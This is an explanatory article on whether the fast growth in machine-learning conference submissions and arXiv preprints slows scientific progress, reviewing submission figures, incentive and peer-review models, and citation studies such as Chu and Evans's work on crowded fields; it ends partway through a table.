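# Paper volume and scientific progress in machine learning: the evidence, and ways to slow submissions

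## How machine-learning papers are judged and how fast their number has grown

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn from data instead of following rules written by a person. Researchers publish mainly at large yearly conferences, and submissions to the best known of these have more than tripled since 2020. Many researchers argue that knowledge has not grown in proportion, and some argue that the surplus of papers now slows the field down. Others think the growth is harmless or good. The dispute now matters in practice because conferences and the largest public archive of papers have started to limit how many papers a single author may submit.

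### From submission to decision

In most sciences, researchers submit papers to journals, which take submissions all year. In machine learning, the leading venues (conferences or journals that select papers) are three conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). AAAI, a broader conference on artificial intelligence, and specialist meetings such as CVPR for computer vision and the ACL conferences for language processing select papers in much the same way. Most follow a yearly schedule. Authors aiming at ICLR 2027 had to register an abstract by September 18, 2026 and upload the full paper a week later, with reviews due out on November 5. The five-day meeting includes invited talks, oral presentations and poster sessions, with workshops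 on the last two days.

A submission is a paper that authors send to a venue for a decision, whether or not it is accepted. Organisers first desk-reject some submissions, which means turning them down without full review, usually for breaking a rule such as the page limit. Reviewers, who are other researchers in the field, then read and score the rest. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) puts the usual number at about three reviewers per paper. ICLR's 2026 meeting had about four reviews per paper, with 76,139 reviews for some 18,700 submissions that passed desk rejection (ICLR, 2026). Reviewers are almost always unpaid. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) notes that much of the work falls to early-career researchers, mainly graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors. Some conferences now require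 authors to review in return for submitting, and authors who do so are called reciprocal reviewers.

Authors answer the reviews in writing, and reviewers may then change their scores. An area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the scores and replies and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs, and program chairs, the researchers who run a conference's selection and set its rules for the year, make the final decisions. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, the program chairs say they looked for agreement between the area chair and the senior area chair whenever reviewers disagreed with one another or with the area chair. Through this process, some papers were accepted over the reviewers' objections, and some with high ratings were rejected.

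NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accept roughly a quarter of submissions. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 (24.5%) in 2025. ICML accepted 6,352 of 23,918 (26.6%) in 2026, according to RIKEN AIP (2026), a Japanese research institute that publishes the totals when it announces its own acceptances. The rate depends a good deal on which submissions are counted. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, or 27.4% of what its chairs counted as valid submissions. But authors withdrew 5,042 papers before a decision, and the chairs desk-rejected 779. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision.

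Authors usually resubmit a rejected paper, revised or not, to the next conference with an open deadline. If every paper had a one-in-four chance of acceptance each time and authors never gave up, the average paper would be submitted four times. Some authors do give up, so the true average is lower, but resubmission still makes the number of submissions in a year much larger than the number of papers written. Adding the totals of several conferences together therefore counts many papers more than once.

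Machine-learning papers also appear in journals and as preprints. Journals such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* use rolling review, with frequent deadlines or none instead of one a year. They remain small compared with the conferences. NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 papers from three journals to its December 2026 meeting, 64 of them from *Transactions*, while its main track accepted 7,900. A preprint is a paper its authors post publicly without peer review. Most preprints in the field go to arXiv, a server that by Physics Today's count hosts nearly 3 million of them across physics, astronomy, economics, computing and other fields. Volunteer moderators check that a paper belongs on the server but do not referee it. Because a preprint can go up months before a conference meets, the conference adds little to a paper's distribution and contributes mainly by selecting papers.

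### Why acceptance matters to authors

The program chairs of ICLR, explaining their submission policies for 2027, give four reasons for peer review. It identifies the work worth attention, since no one can read more than a small fraction of what the field produces. It should also push authors to make their work sounder before they present it, and it lends the work credibility with outsiders, such as policymakers, who cannot judge its technical merit. Finally, universities, companies and funders use acceptance to decide who gets jobs, tenure, grants and computing time, because they cannot wait the years it often takes for the real impact of research to show.

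That last function gives authors a motive to submit that has little to do with sharing findings. Reiter (2026), in *what is the purpose of acl conferences*, writes that many people hear they need a fixed number of papers in good venues to start a PhD, finish one, find a job or win promotion. Reiter, who works on language generation, suspects that much of the recent increase in submissions to the ACL conferences comes from people trying to meet such targets, and sees no reason to volunteer time to improve a stranger's CV. Reiter offers no data for this suspicion. But if it is even partly right, the number of submissions depends on the job market as well as the supply of findings, and can rise even when the supply of findings does not.

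### The growth in figures

| Venue | Submissions | Share accepted | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | | NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | | Arbuzov and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 24.5% | NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | 25.7% | Arbuzov and colleagues |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 32% | ICLR |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 27% | ICLR |
| ICML 2026 | 23,918 | 26.6% | RIKEN AIP |
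| AAAI-26 | nearly 29,000 | | Verma |

NeurIPS submissions dipped slightly in 2021, then grew by about 20% a year to reach 15,671 in 2024 (RIKEN AIP, 2024). They grew by 38% in 2025 and 42% in 2026. The acceptance rate was almost the same in 2024 (25.8%) and 2026 (25.7%), so the number of accepted papers grew about as fast as submissions. The chairs of the 2025 meeting say that venue space had a negligible effect on their decisions. ICLR accepted a somewhat smaller share of submissions in 2026 than in 2025, but still accepted about 1,650 more papers.

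Press reports and social media posts put submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, about three times the year before, but this figure does not come from a count by the conference. Hiemstra (2026) posted it in October with a screenshot in which another researcher states that the 2027 meeting drew more submissions than all earlier ones combined. The table in the screenshot lists 55,972 beside the year 2026, which is almost certainly the running total since 2013, because the official count for 2026 alone is 19,525. ICLR was small in its early years, with 67 submissions in 2013 and 1,013 in 2018 according to the unofficial tally in Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics*, and the official counts for 2025 and 2026 make up 31,128 of the 55,972.

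Early submission totals are also hard to compare with official ones, because they often include papers that break the formatting rules, which official totals often leave out. AAAI-26 received nearly 29,000 papers, of which 22,977 remained after the organisers removed those that broke submission policies. Different counting probably also explains why a note by RIKEN AIP (2025) gives 23,680 main-track submissions, with a 17.6% acceptance rate. The note labels the conference AAAI-25, but a total that size fits AAAI-26, which drew about twice as many papers as its predecessor. If ICLR's 60,000 fell by a fifth, as AAAI-26's total did, about 47,500 would remain, still well over twice ICLR's 2026 total.

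Submissions to arXiv followed a similar curve. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports from the server's own counts that monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then roughly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. They rose to a record 42,152 in October 2026, the first month of a new limit on how many papers one author may submit in a given period, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). These totals cover every subject on the server. In cs.AI, the category for artificial intelligence, submissions grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026, as the biologist Avasthi (2026) notes.

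Boboris attributes part of the rise to AI tools that make some stages of research faster. The tools can hardly explain all of it. ICLR's chairs say that much of the growth in machine learning came before AI tools could do a substantive share of the work, and NeurIPS was already growing by a fifth a year in the early 2020s. The tools may explain the faster growth since then.

### The case against volume

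Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of the complaint in *Position*, arguing that the present model of a few huge, centralised conferences is unsustainable. Their main measurement uses CSRankings, a public database of computer-science publications by faculty. They divide the number of papers in an area by its number of "effective" faculty, counting a professor active in several areas as a fraction in each. For AI, this ratio more than doubled within a decade to over 4.5 papers per effective faculty member a year, more than twice the figure for other parts of computer science. Total AI publications reached 21,400 in 2024 and would exceed 65,000 by 2030 if they followed an exponential trend fitted to the past decade.

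Chen and colleagues argue that such intense competition rewards quantity over depth. Researchers tune a method until it slightly beats the best published score, or try analyses until one yields a publishable result, producing what they call an "illusion of progress". The useful life of a result has also shrunk, often to under seven months, so work is out of date by the time its authors present it, and a rejected paper may no longer be novel enough when it is resubmitted. Chen and colleagues cite the rejection of Mamba, a model architecture that later became widely influential, as an example of good work overlooked among so many submissions.

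The numbers are solid enough as a record of volume, but they give less support to the conclusion. The denominator counts only professors, so a professor who takes on twice as many students will appear twice as productive even if nobody is writing any faster. Chen and colleagues measure publication counts, travel emissions and the mood of 405 Reddit threads, none of which directly shows how much the field has learned. They infer the illusion of progress from the incentives, and they may well be right.

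The ICLR 2027 chairs make a narrower argument, about reviewers' attention. Newcomers outnumber experts in a field that grows this fast, so there may not be enough qualified reviewers for everything people want to publish. The chairs say AI has made the shortage worse, because people can now use it to produce "paper-shaped objects" whose claims they cannot verify. They add that established researchers feel the pressure too and submit more than the community can review. The chairs do not claim that machine learning would advance faster with fewer papers, and a reader can favor limiting submissions for their reasons without believing that it would.

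### Three claims that often travel together

Much of the public argument runs together claims that need different evidence:

1. Diminishing returns: the field learns more as papers multiply, but by less than in proportion.
2. Harm: beyond some point, extra papers reduce how much the field learns.
3. Benefit: extra papers add to what the field learns, even if each adds little.

Returns are diminishing if the field learns less per paper as the number of papers grows. The growth is harmful if the field learns less in total each year, and beneficial if it learns more. If the field learned 1.5 times as much in 2026 as in 2020 while NeurIPS submissions rose 3.2 times, progress per paper would have dropped by more than half, but the extra papers could still all have been worth having. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't show that anyone should publish less. Harm and diminishing returns are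 easy to confuse because a field that learns less in total from more papers also learns less per paper.

People who argue that the growing number of papers does harm suggest several ways it could. Overloaded reviewers may choose papers less well. The NeurIPS 2025 chairs had to recruit more first-time area chairs and write that scale makes the process noisier, though they judge that their decisions still met the standard of earlier years. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, also says in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) in the news site 404 Media that a relatively small proportion of authors send in many low-quality papers, and that sound papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Thin slicing, or splitting one piece of work into several papers with small variations, adds to the reading without adding findings, and arXiv's staff report seeing more of it.

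Avasthi argues that the growth in papers can benefit science. Someone working with AI tools and automated laboratories can get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and the work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the answers. On this view, limiting submissions makes the amount of science on record depend on how many hours volunteers can spare. This objection is stronger against limits at arXiv, where posting a paper requires only a light check, than against limits at conferences, where every submission takes several experts' time and an excluded paper can still be posted as a preprint.

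Trends over time cannot show whether the growth in papers has helped or harmed progress, because the same years also brought more researchers, more money and better tools. Nobody can observe how the field would have fared in 2026 with a third of the submissions. A submission limit might lead researchers to write fewer papers, or they might write the same papers and submit fewer of them to conferences, which would reduce reviewers' work but leave the literature unchanged.

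### Standing in for progress

Knowledge has no unit of measurement, so these charts cannot plot it against the number of papers. The ICLR chairs describe review as a judgment on two separate scales, which explains much of why knowledge is hard to measure. The first is whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, which is mostly objective but can take an enormous amount of work to check. The second is whether the finding is new and important, which they call "entirely subjective", a product of the community's shared taste. Researchers who study how much papers add to knowledge therefore use indirect measures.

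Citations, the number of later papers that refer to a given one, are easy to count, and records of them go back decades. But citation counts inflate as the literature grows, and they favor papers that get noticed. Re-running published results tests whether they hold up, which is close to the ICLR chairs' first scale, but a reproducible result can still be of no interest to anyone.

Expert judgment comes closest to measuring scientific progress directly, but experts can be checked only against other experts. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their simulations of peer review, which they calibrated to how often two NeurIPS committees agreed. Their model counts a taste shared by every reader as quality, whether or not the taste is sound. Benchmark gains, meaning improvements in AI systems' scores on standard tests, don't depend on opinion, and machine learning has unusually many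 of them for a science. But scores also rise because companies spend more on computing power, so it is hard to tell from a steep rise which papers contributed to it. Chen and colleagues also blame the illusion on the habit of tuning a method to slightly beat the best published score.

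## Models of why more papers need not bring more progress

Because every measure of progress is open to dispute, several researchers instead model how authors, readers and reviewers behave, and work out what happens to knowledge as the number of papers grows. Such a model shows what one must assume to conclude that machine learning has too many papers, but it cannot prove that conclusion. Most of the models describe journals or laboratory sciences, so they apply to machine-learning conferences only where the incentives are similar.

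### Readers with a fixed amount of attention

If a field's researchers can read only a limited number of papers, papers beyond that number help only by giving readers a better set to choose from. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models a similar limit on the time people spend checking papers. Each author has a reputation, which is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it, or check it and use it only if it is correct. Readers gain from using correct results and lose from using wrong ones, and checking takes time from a fixed supply that the whole field shares. Authors write more papers as writing gets easier.

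Readers in this model check only authors of middling reputation. An unknown author's paper is probably wrong and a star's is probably right, so checking either isn't worth the time. If the gain from a correct result is 1, the loss from a wrong one is 2, and checking a paper takes time worth 0.3, readers check authors who are right between 30% and 85% of the time. As papers multiply, time for checking becomes scarcer and more valuable. When the time to check a paper is worth 0.6, the range narrows to 60% to 70%, and at two-thirds it disappears. Readers check as many papers as before, but these make up a share of the total that shrinks toward zero. They believe everyone whose reputation is above two-thirds and ignore everyone below.

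This is weaker support for the claim of harm than it may seem. Kuhle assumes that using a trusted paper takes no attention. A paper by an author who is right 90% of the time is then worth 0.7 to someone who trusts it blindly (an expected gain of 0.9 minus an expected loss of 0.2), and readers benefit from every additional one, though they lose the chance to discover a good paper by an unknown author or catch a famous author's mistake. Reading a trusted paper does take time, and if the model included that time, the benefit would stop growing once readers ran out of hours, which would be an extreme case of diminishing returns but not harm.

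If AI tools reduce the time needed to check a paper faster than they reduce the effort needed to write one, readers check a wider range of authors. In Kuhle's example, checking time falls twice as fast as writing effort, and readers end up checking everything.

Readers could also stop reading individual papers and ask an AI system to report the majority view. Adding papers then improves the summary only if they are written independently, so that their errors cancel out. Papers that copy one AI system's answer share its errors. Kuhle calculates that if independently written papers are right 80% of the time, the summary is reliable only while such copies make up less than 37.5% of the literature. Above that share, the summary repeats the AI system's answer, right or wrong.

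### Rewards for the number of papers

Kuhle takes each author's reliability as given. Other models let it change in response to how science rewards its authors.

Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, model a researcher with a fixed budget of 2,000 data points who wants the best possible career. The researcher divides the budget between exploratory studies, which look for something new, and confirmatory studies, which check earlier findings, and decides how large to make each exploratory study. Journals publish an exploratory study only if its result is statistically significant, and they prefer larger samples. The model assumes that one in five new hypotheses is true. Each additional paper helps the researcher's career a little less than the last, and novel findings earn a bonus.

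In the model, a researcher does best by putting most of their effort into small exploratory studies. These studies have a statistical power of only 10% to 40%, meaning that is their chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and about half of the published findings are wrong.

Under the model's default values, a researcher publishes more papers by running small studies. Suppose the whole budget goes on exploratory studies that compare two groups, and a real effect separates the groups by 0.43 standard deviations (equivalent to the model's typical correlation of 0.21). With 20 data points in each group, the budget covers 33 studies and yields about 2.6 published papers, of which 1.5 are right and 1.1 wrong. With 85 in each group, enough to detect a real effect about 80% of the time, it covers ten or eleven studies and yields 2.0 papers, of which 1.6 are right and 0.4 wrong. The small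 studies produce about 30% more papers and almost three times as many false ones, with no gain in true findings. According to Higginson and Munafò, the best sample size for a researcher's career would quadruple if false positives did nothing to advance it.

Higginson and Munafò also find that judging researchers on only a few of their best papers can make matters worse. If a few novel results decide a career, researchers have even more reason to run many small studies and hope that some look striking. Higginson and Munafò suggest that hiring committees instead count more of a researcher's output and give less weight to novelty. Their result concerns what committees reward and does not directly address limits on how many papers someone may submit. But a submission limit could have the same effect if researchers responded by running twenty quick projects and submitting the four with the best-looking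 numbers.

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) find a similar decline that nobody plans. They simulate 100 honest laboratories testing hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Laboratories differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false positives, and the careful ones take longer over each project. Journals publish new findings only when they are positive. In each round, an old laboratory closes and a successful one founds a successor that copies its methods with small random changes. Careless laboratories publish more, so more successors copy them, and average effort falls to the bottom of its range.

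Smaldino and McElreath's equations give the size of the reward for carelessness. The false-positive rate is W / (1 + (1 − W)e), where W is power and e is effort. A careful laboratory, at the starting values of 0.8 and 75, has a rate of 5%. A careless one, with the same power but the minimum effort of 1, has a rate of 67% and starts projects 1.6 times as often. It publishes almost nine times as many new findings, and 88% of them are false, compared with 36% for the careful laboratory. It also publishes 1.6 times as many true findings, because it tests more hypotheses. Whether science has lost anything depends on whether readers can pick out the true findings, and the model does not include readers. If their attention is limited to a fixed amount, the mechanism becomes an argument for harm, because they would spend most of their time on false results.

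Replication does little to stop the decline in effort in Smaldino and McElreath's model. Effort still fell, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications and the original laboratory's penalty for a failed replication was 100 times its reward for a new finding. Smaldino and McElreath's 2023 correction reports a coding error in the runs where laboratories could change their own replication rates. The error does not affect the runs with fixed rates, and they say their conclusions stand. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes an independent rebuilding of the model, which Smaldino and McElreath joined only later, to discuss the results. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019) presents the two measures in its title as ways to slow the decline.

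As evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath collect 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this neither improved nor worsened between 1960 and 2011. This is better evidence that weak methods persist than that they spread.

Machine-learning researchers rarely choose a sample size in this sense, but they do choose how many times to repeat a training run, how many benchmarks to use and how carefully to tune the older methods they compare against. Saving effort on any of these makes a positive result easier to get.

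### Races to publish first

Fear of being scooped can lower the quality of research even when scientists aren't rewarded for publishing more papers. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models a scientist who invests in starting a project and then decides how long to work on it before publishing. More time improves the work but increases the risk that a rival publishes first and takes most of the credit. Projects with high potential attract more entrants, so scientists rush them the most.

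Hill and Stein tested this on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. The archive suits the test because it includes objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. They estimated each structure's potential from what scientists could have known in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Then they compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 60% more likely to be part of a race, a gap of only 4 percentage points. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

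Quality might fall as potential rises simply because important proteins are harder to work on. Controlling for complexity barely changed the estimates, but a comparison with federally funded structural-genomics teams is a more convincing check. These teams are meant to deposit a wide variety of structures and care less about being first. About 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other teams' structures. As potential rose, the quality of their structures fell less steeply than that of other teams. In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who believed they faced more competition said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

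This evidence is stronger than the evidence for any of the other mechanisms, but the harm Hill and Stein found was mostly temporary. Later teams deposited better versions of the same structures and recovered most of the lost quality. That duplicated work was expensive, because improving a structure nearly always takes a new experiment, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

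The study also concerns rivals racing to answer the same question, which is different from there being many papers. Twice as many papers on twice as many questions would create no extra races. Machine learning may still be prone to races because its results go out of date so quickly.

Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, reach a similar conclusion with simulated scientists. When rewards go to whoever is first, the population evolves towards smaller samples, and the average study becomes less reliable and less informative. Making each study harder to set up reduces this effect, as does increasing the reward for results that come second (scoop protection). If harder set-up discourages scientists from running many flimsy studies, then AI tools that make set-up easier should encourage such studies.

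### Reviewers as a common resource

An author who submits a paper uses other people's time without paying for it. In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) model what happens when many authors do this at once. An elite journal has room for a fixed share of the papers a community writes. Paper quality follows a normal distribution, and authors have a rough idea of how good their own paper is. They submit whenever the chance of acceptance justifies the cost of submitting. If acceptance is worth five times that cost, anyone with at least a 20% chance will submit.

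More submissions force the journal to use less expert reviewers or to ask more of the good ones, which makes reviews less accurate. Acceptance then depends more on luck, so weaker papers have a better chance and researchers start submitting them too. These extra submissions strain reviewers further. A rise in the career value of acceptance therefore increases submissions by more than it would if review accuracy stayed constant, and a temporary surge takes longer to fade.

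Reviewers' load is heavier when there are several equally good journals, because authors can send a rejected paper to the next one. Bergstrom and Gross consider the extreme case in which authors know exactly how good their papers are and never run out of journals. Only the best papers are then submitted, each to one journal after another until one accepts it. The weakest of these papers has a 20% chance at each journal, so it needs five attempts on average. The only effect of all this reviewing is to deter authors with weaker papers from submitting.

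Journals that share reviewers have little individual reason to reduce the reviewers' workload. A journal with its own private group of reviewers would desk-reject many papers to save their time. When journals share reviewers, each journal gets the full benefit of every review it requests, but the reviewers have less time for the other journals. Every journal therefore sends out more papers than would be best for all of them together.

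Most of the losers in this model are authors and reviewers. Noisier reviewing can raise or lower the quality of what readers see, and in the example with several journals, readers end up with better papers. But Bergstrom and Gross treat the quality of papers as given, so they leave out authors who submit half-finished work because they expect acceptance to be a lottery. They also assume limited room for accepted papers, so a rush of submissions lowers everyone's chances and discourages the weakest submissions. NeurIPS has kept its acceptance rate steady, so its authors have not faced that deterrent.

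In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) makes the stronger claim that making research easier to produce can reduce the total amount of verified knowledge. In the model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only the scope of a project. Scope used to be a sign of quality because weaker researchers found ambitious projects harder to produce. As production gets easier, they can imitate stronger researchers more easily. The editor can demand still more ambitious projects, which take longer to review, or treat strong and weak researchers more alike. Either way, reviewers spend more time on weaker work. They volunteer according to how much they expect to contribute, so some give less time. Once production becomes easy enough, verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions.

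The conclusion depends on the editor being unable to see quality directly. Achim shows that if the editor could, making papers easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge and could increase it. Some evidence suggests that polished writing is becoming a poor guide to quality. Achim cites Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that among manuscripts written with AI help, more sophisticated writing was associated with lower publication success, the reverse of the pattern among other manuscripts.

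Another model suggests that the effect of more papers may depend on how many there already are. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes a simulation by Tan and colleagues in which a journal receives a growing number of submissions. The journal's quality rose at first, because it had more papers to choose from, then declined once submissions passed a saturation point. If machine learning works this way, growth in submissions could help in some years and hurt in others.

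### When sharing more helps a group

Researchers also learn from papers what others have found, so a rule that delays papers delays that knowledge. Michael Strevens (2017), a philosopher of science, uses models of discovery to defend the norm that scientists should share what they know. Competing teams reach a goal sooner if they pool their results, but the credit for being first gives each team a reason to hold back. Strevens argues that all of them may be better off if everyone shares, so every scientist would have reason to agree to the norm. Scientists can share early through preprints and short papers on partial results.

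Groups that learn faster are not always more accurate. *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!* (Angere and Olsson, 2017) reviews studies of how connections between a group's members affect its problem solving. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found in simulations that densely connected groups learn faster but settle on the wrong answer more often. In a laboratory experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone, people guessed numbers over 15 rounds and could see some of the others' scores. When the best answer was hard to find, fully connected groups quickly converged on a decent one and stayed there.

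Angere and Olsson's simulation has 25 inquirers trying to work out whether a claim is true. They start near 50–50, and their evidence is right 55% of the time on average (75% in other runs). They also hear each other's opinions, and they use the rules of probability to update their belief in the claim and their trust in each colleague and in their own evidence. With unrestricted communication, more links between inquirers made the group less accurate. Inquirers who worked alone gained about five times as much confidence in the truth as members of a fully connected group. When a group leaned the wrong way early on, its members kept repeating the error to each other until some concluded that their own correct evidence was unreliable.

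The result changed when Angere and Olsson let inquirers repeat an opinion only after finding new evidence for it themselves. If inquirers also kept quiet until they were almost certain, more links between them improved their average accuracy. The majority's verdict was still best with little or no communication. Angere and Olsson conclude that the common advice to publish early and often is bad for science.

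Their simulation is a better argument against repetition than against volume. A paper with a new experiment would pass their test, but papers that split one study into several would often fail it. They probably also overstate the damage, because the inquirers in their simulation share only a verdict. Machine-learning papers usually come with data, and often code, so a sceptical reader can check whether two papers rest on the same evidence.

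### Equal odds, and a worked example

According to the equal-odds rule, which the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed from studies of creative careers, every paper has the same chance of being a hit. A researcher with a 2% hit rate will average two hits from 100 papers and four from 200, so hits rise in proportion to output. In Times Higher Education's *Academics who publish frequently 'have more highly cited articles'* (2016), the Swedish researcher Ulf Sandström similarly argues that nobody gets creative work right the first time and that interesting results take many trials.

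The rule matters for submission limits because it implies that authors cannot predict which of their papers will be hits. In that case, halving the number of papers halves the number of hits. The loss is much smaller if authors can predict their hits. In one of the settings that Bergstrom and Gross use, authors judge their own papers with an error as large as the spread in quality between papers. If everyone in that setting dropped the papers they rated in the bottom half, only about 1% of the papers more than two standard deviations above average would disappear.

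Even if the rule holds, "in proportion" can mean different things. Suppose each paper's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and a field grows from 30,000 papers to 60,000. The table gives quality in standard deviations above the average paper.

| | 30,000 papers | 60,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers above 2 | 683 | 1,365 |
| Papers above 3 | 40.5 | 81 |
| Expected quality of the single best paper | 4.11 | 4.27 |
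| Average quality of 300 papers read, perfect selection | 2.67 | 2.89 |
| Average quality of 300 papers read, imperfect selection | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| Average quality of 300 papers read, random selection | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the number of papers doubles the number above any fixed quality bar, but improves the best paper by only 0.16 standard deviations. Progress would therefore double if it is an accumulation of solid results, but hardly change if a few outstanding papers drive the field. The small gain in the best paper depends heavily on the assumption that quality follows a normal curve, which makes extreme quality very rare. If the number of papers above a given quality instead fell in inverse proportion to the square of that quality, as in some distributions with long tails, doubling the papers would raise the expected quality of the best one by 41%.

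The assumption that papers are independent draws from the same distribution matters just as much. If the additional 30,000 papers were on average one standard deviation worse than the first 30,000, only about one of them would score above 3, instead of 40. That could happen if the extra papers came mostly from people trying to meet a publication target.

The last three rows cover someone who reads 300 papers a year while the field doubles in size. With perfect selection, the average paper this person reads improves by 0.23 standard deviations, while random selection brings no gain. The row for imperfect selection assumes that the reader chooses by a signal, such as acceptance at a good conference, whose correlation with quality is 0.5. The gain is then half as large. If the extra submissions made the signal slightly less accurate, so that the correlation fell to 0.46, this gain would vanish,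 and any further fall would leave the reader worse off than before the field doubled.

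## Citation studies across the sciences

A larger literature helps readers only if they can still find its best papers, and citation records provide the most evidence on whether they do. The records cover nearly every science over several decades, so researchers can compare large fields with small ones and later years with earlier ones. Most of the large studies rely on papers from before 2015, which predate machine learning's fastest growth.

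### Crowded fields and a settled canon

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, give the best-known argument that a field can publish too much. They describe two ways this could slow progress. The first is that readers who face more papers than they can consider come to understand each new paper by its relation to famous ones. An idea that fits no familiar category is then harder to publish and finds fewer readers, so authors tie their work to well-known papers and avoid ideas they can't explain that way.

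The other explanation is about how ideas spread. A good idea usually gains ground gradually, as each person who cites it leads others to it. Chu and Evans compare this to a sandpile. If sand falls one grain at a time, a single grain can occasionally start an avalanche across the whole pile. If it falls fast, many small avalanches run into each other and none gets far.

Chu and Evans tested the argument on 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations they received. The data came from Web of Science, a commercial database that sorts papers into 241 subjects. They treated each subject as a field and measured its size by the number of papers published in it in a year.

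Citations were more unequal in larger fields. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every paper gets the same share of citations and 1 when one paper gets them all. It reached about 0.5 in the largest fields, roughly the level for incomes in the most unequal countries. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations and the least-cited half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 16.7% and the least-cited half just over 20%.

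In larger fields, the ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year. Chu and Evans ranked each field's 50 most-cited papers every year and correlated the ranking with the next year's. They estimate a correlation of 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000, where 1 would mean that the order never changed. In the largest fields, the top papers received about as many citations each year as the year before, while the yearly count fell by about 17% for papers just outside the top 1% and by nearly a quarter for those further down.

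New papers in large fields were less likely ever to reach the top 0.1% by citations, but those that did got there faster. Among papers from 1980 that reached it, the estimated median time was nine years in a field of 1,000 papers and under a year in a field of 100,000. Chu and Evans take this as evidence that such papers did not spread gradually, since readers who discover work through other papers' reference lists could hardly have found them that fast.

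Fields also grow as they age, which gives a rival explanation. A young field may try many directions, settle on a productive one and then grow because of it. Chu and Evans say they can't rule this out directly. The regressions in their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* hold the year and the subject constant. In these, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation between successive top-50 lists by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would add 0.18, a little over a third of the simple difference between small fields (0.25) and large ones (0.74). So size still matters, but most of that difference probably comes from age or from other lasting differences between the fields.

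The same regressions are evidence against another explanation, that only newcomers trained in a crowded field rely on famous papers. In electrical engineering, a given author was about 2 percentage points more likely to cite a top-0.1% paper when the field was ten times larger. The field's size when the author entered it made much less difference.

It's less clear that a settled list of top papers is bad. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) considers whether the most-cited papers describe useful methods and gather citations simply because there are more scientists to use them. The column rejects this explanation for physics, where one of the top papers in *Applied Physics Letters* helped its author win a Nobel Prize for the blue LED. But it fits molecular biology, Chu and Evans's own example of a field that has kept moving. The field's most-cited paper, published in 1976, has led the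 list every year since 1982 because it describes a way to measure protein, which biologists still do.

Many of machine learning's most-cited papers also introduce tools, such as the training algorithm Adam. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blogger found Chu and Evans's hypothesis very plausible but made an exception for tools that a small laboratory can check for itself, giving deep learning as an example. If a method visibly works, people adopt it whether or not it fits the canon. The exception probably covers much of machine learning, though not its theory or its less testable ideas.

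Chu and Evans also acknowledge that progress may happen in specialties smaller than their 241 subjects. They don't recommend limiting the number of papers. They doubt that anyone could reduce it, and warn that a limit without other changes to incentives might push authors towards safe work close to the canon.

### A score for breaking with the past

Chu and Evans's last two predictions were that crowded fields would publish a smaller share of work that changes a field's direction, and that a new paper would be less likely to change it dramatically. To test them they used the disruption index, also called the CD index (for consolidation and disruption), which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. The idea is that a disruptive paper makes its own sources unnecessary, so later authors cite it without citing what it built on. The usual version looks at papers from the following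 five years and counts three groups:

- F, the papers that cite the given paper but none of its references
- B, the papers that cite both the given paper and at least one of its references
- R, the papers that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself

The index is (F − B) / (F + B + R). It runs from −1 for work that only consolidates to 1 for work that only disrupts. If ten later papers cite a paper but none of its references (F), four cite both (B) and six cite only the references (R), the score is (10 − 4) / 20, or 0.3.

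The first two rows of this table show Chu and Evans's estimates for fields of different sizes. The last row is the second row multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers published by the field in a year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
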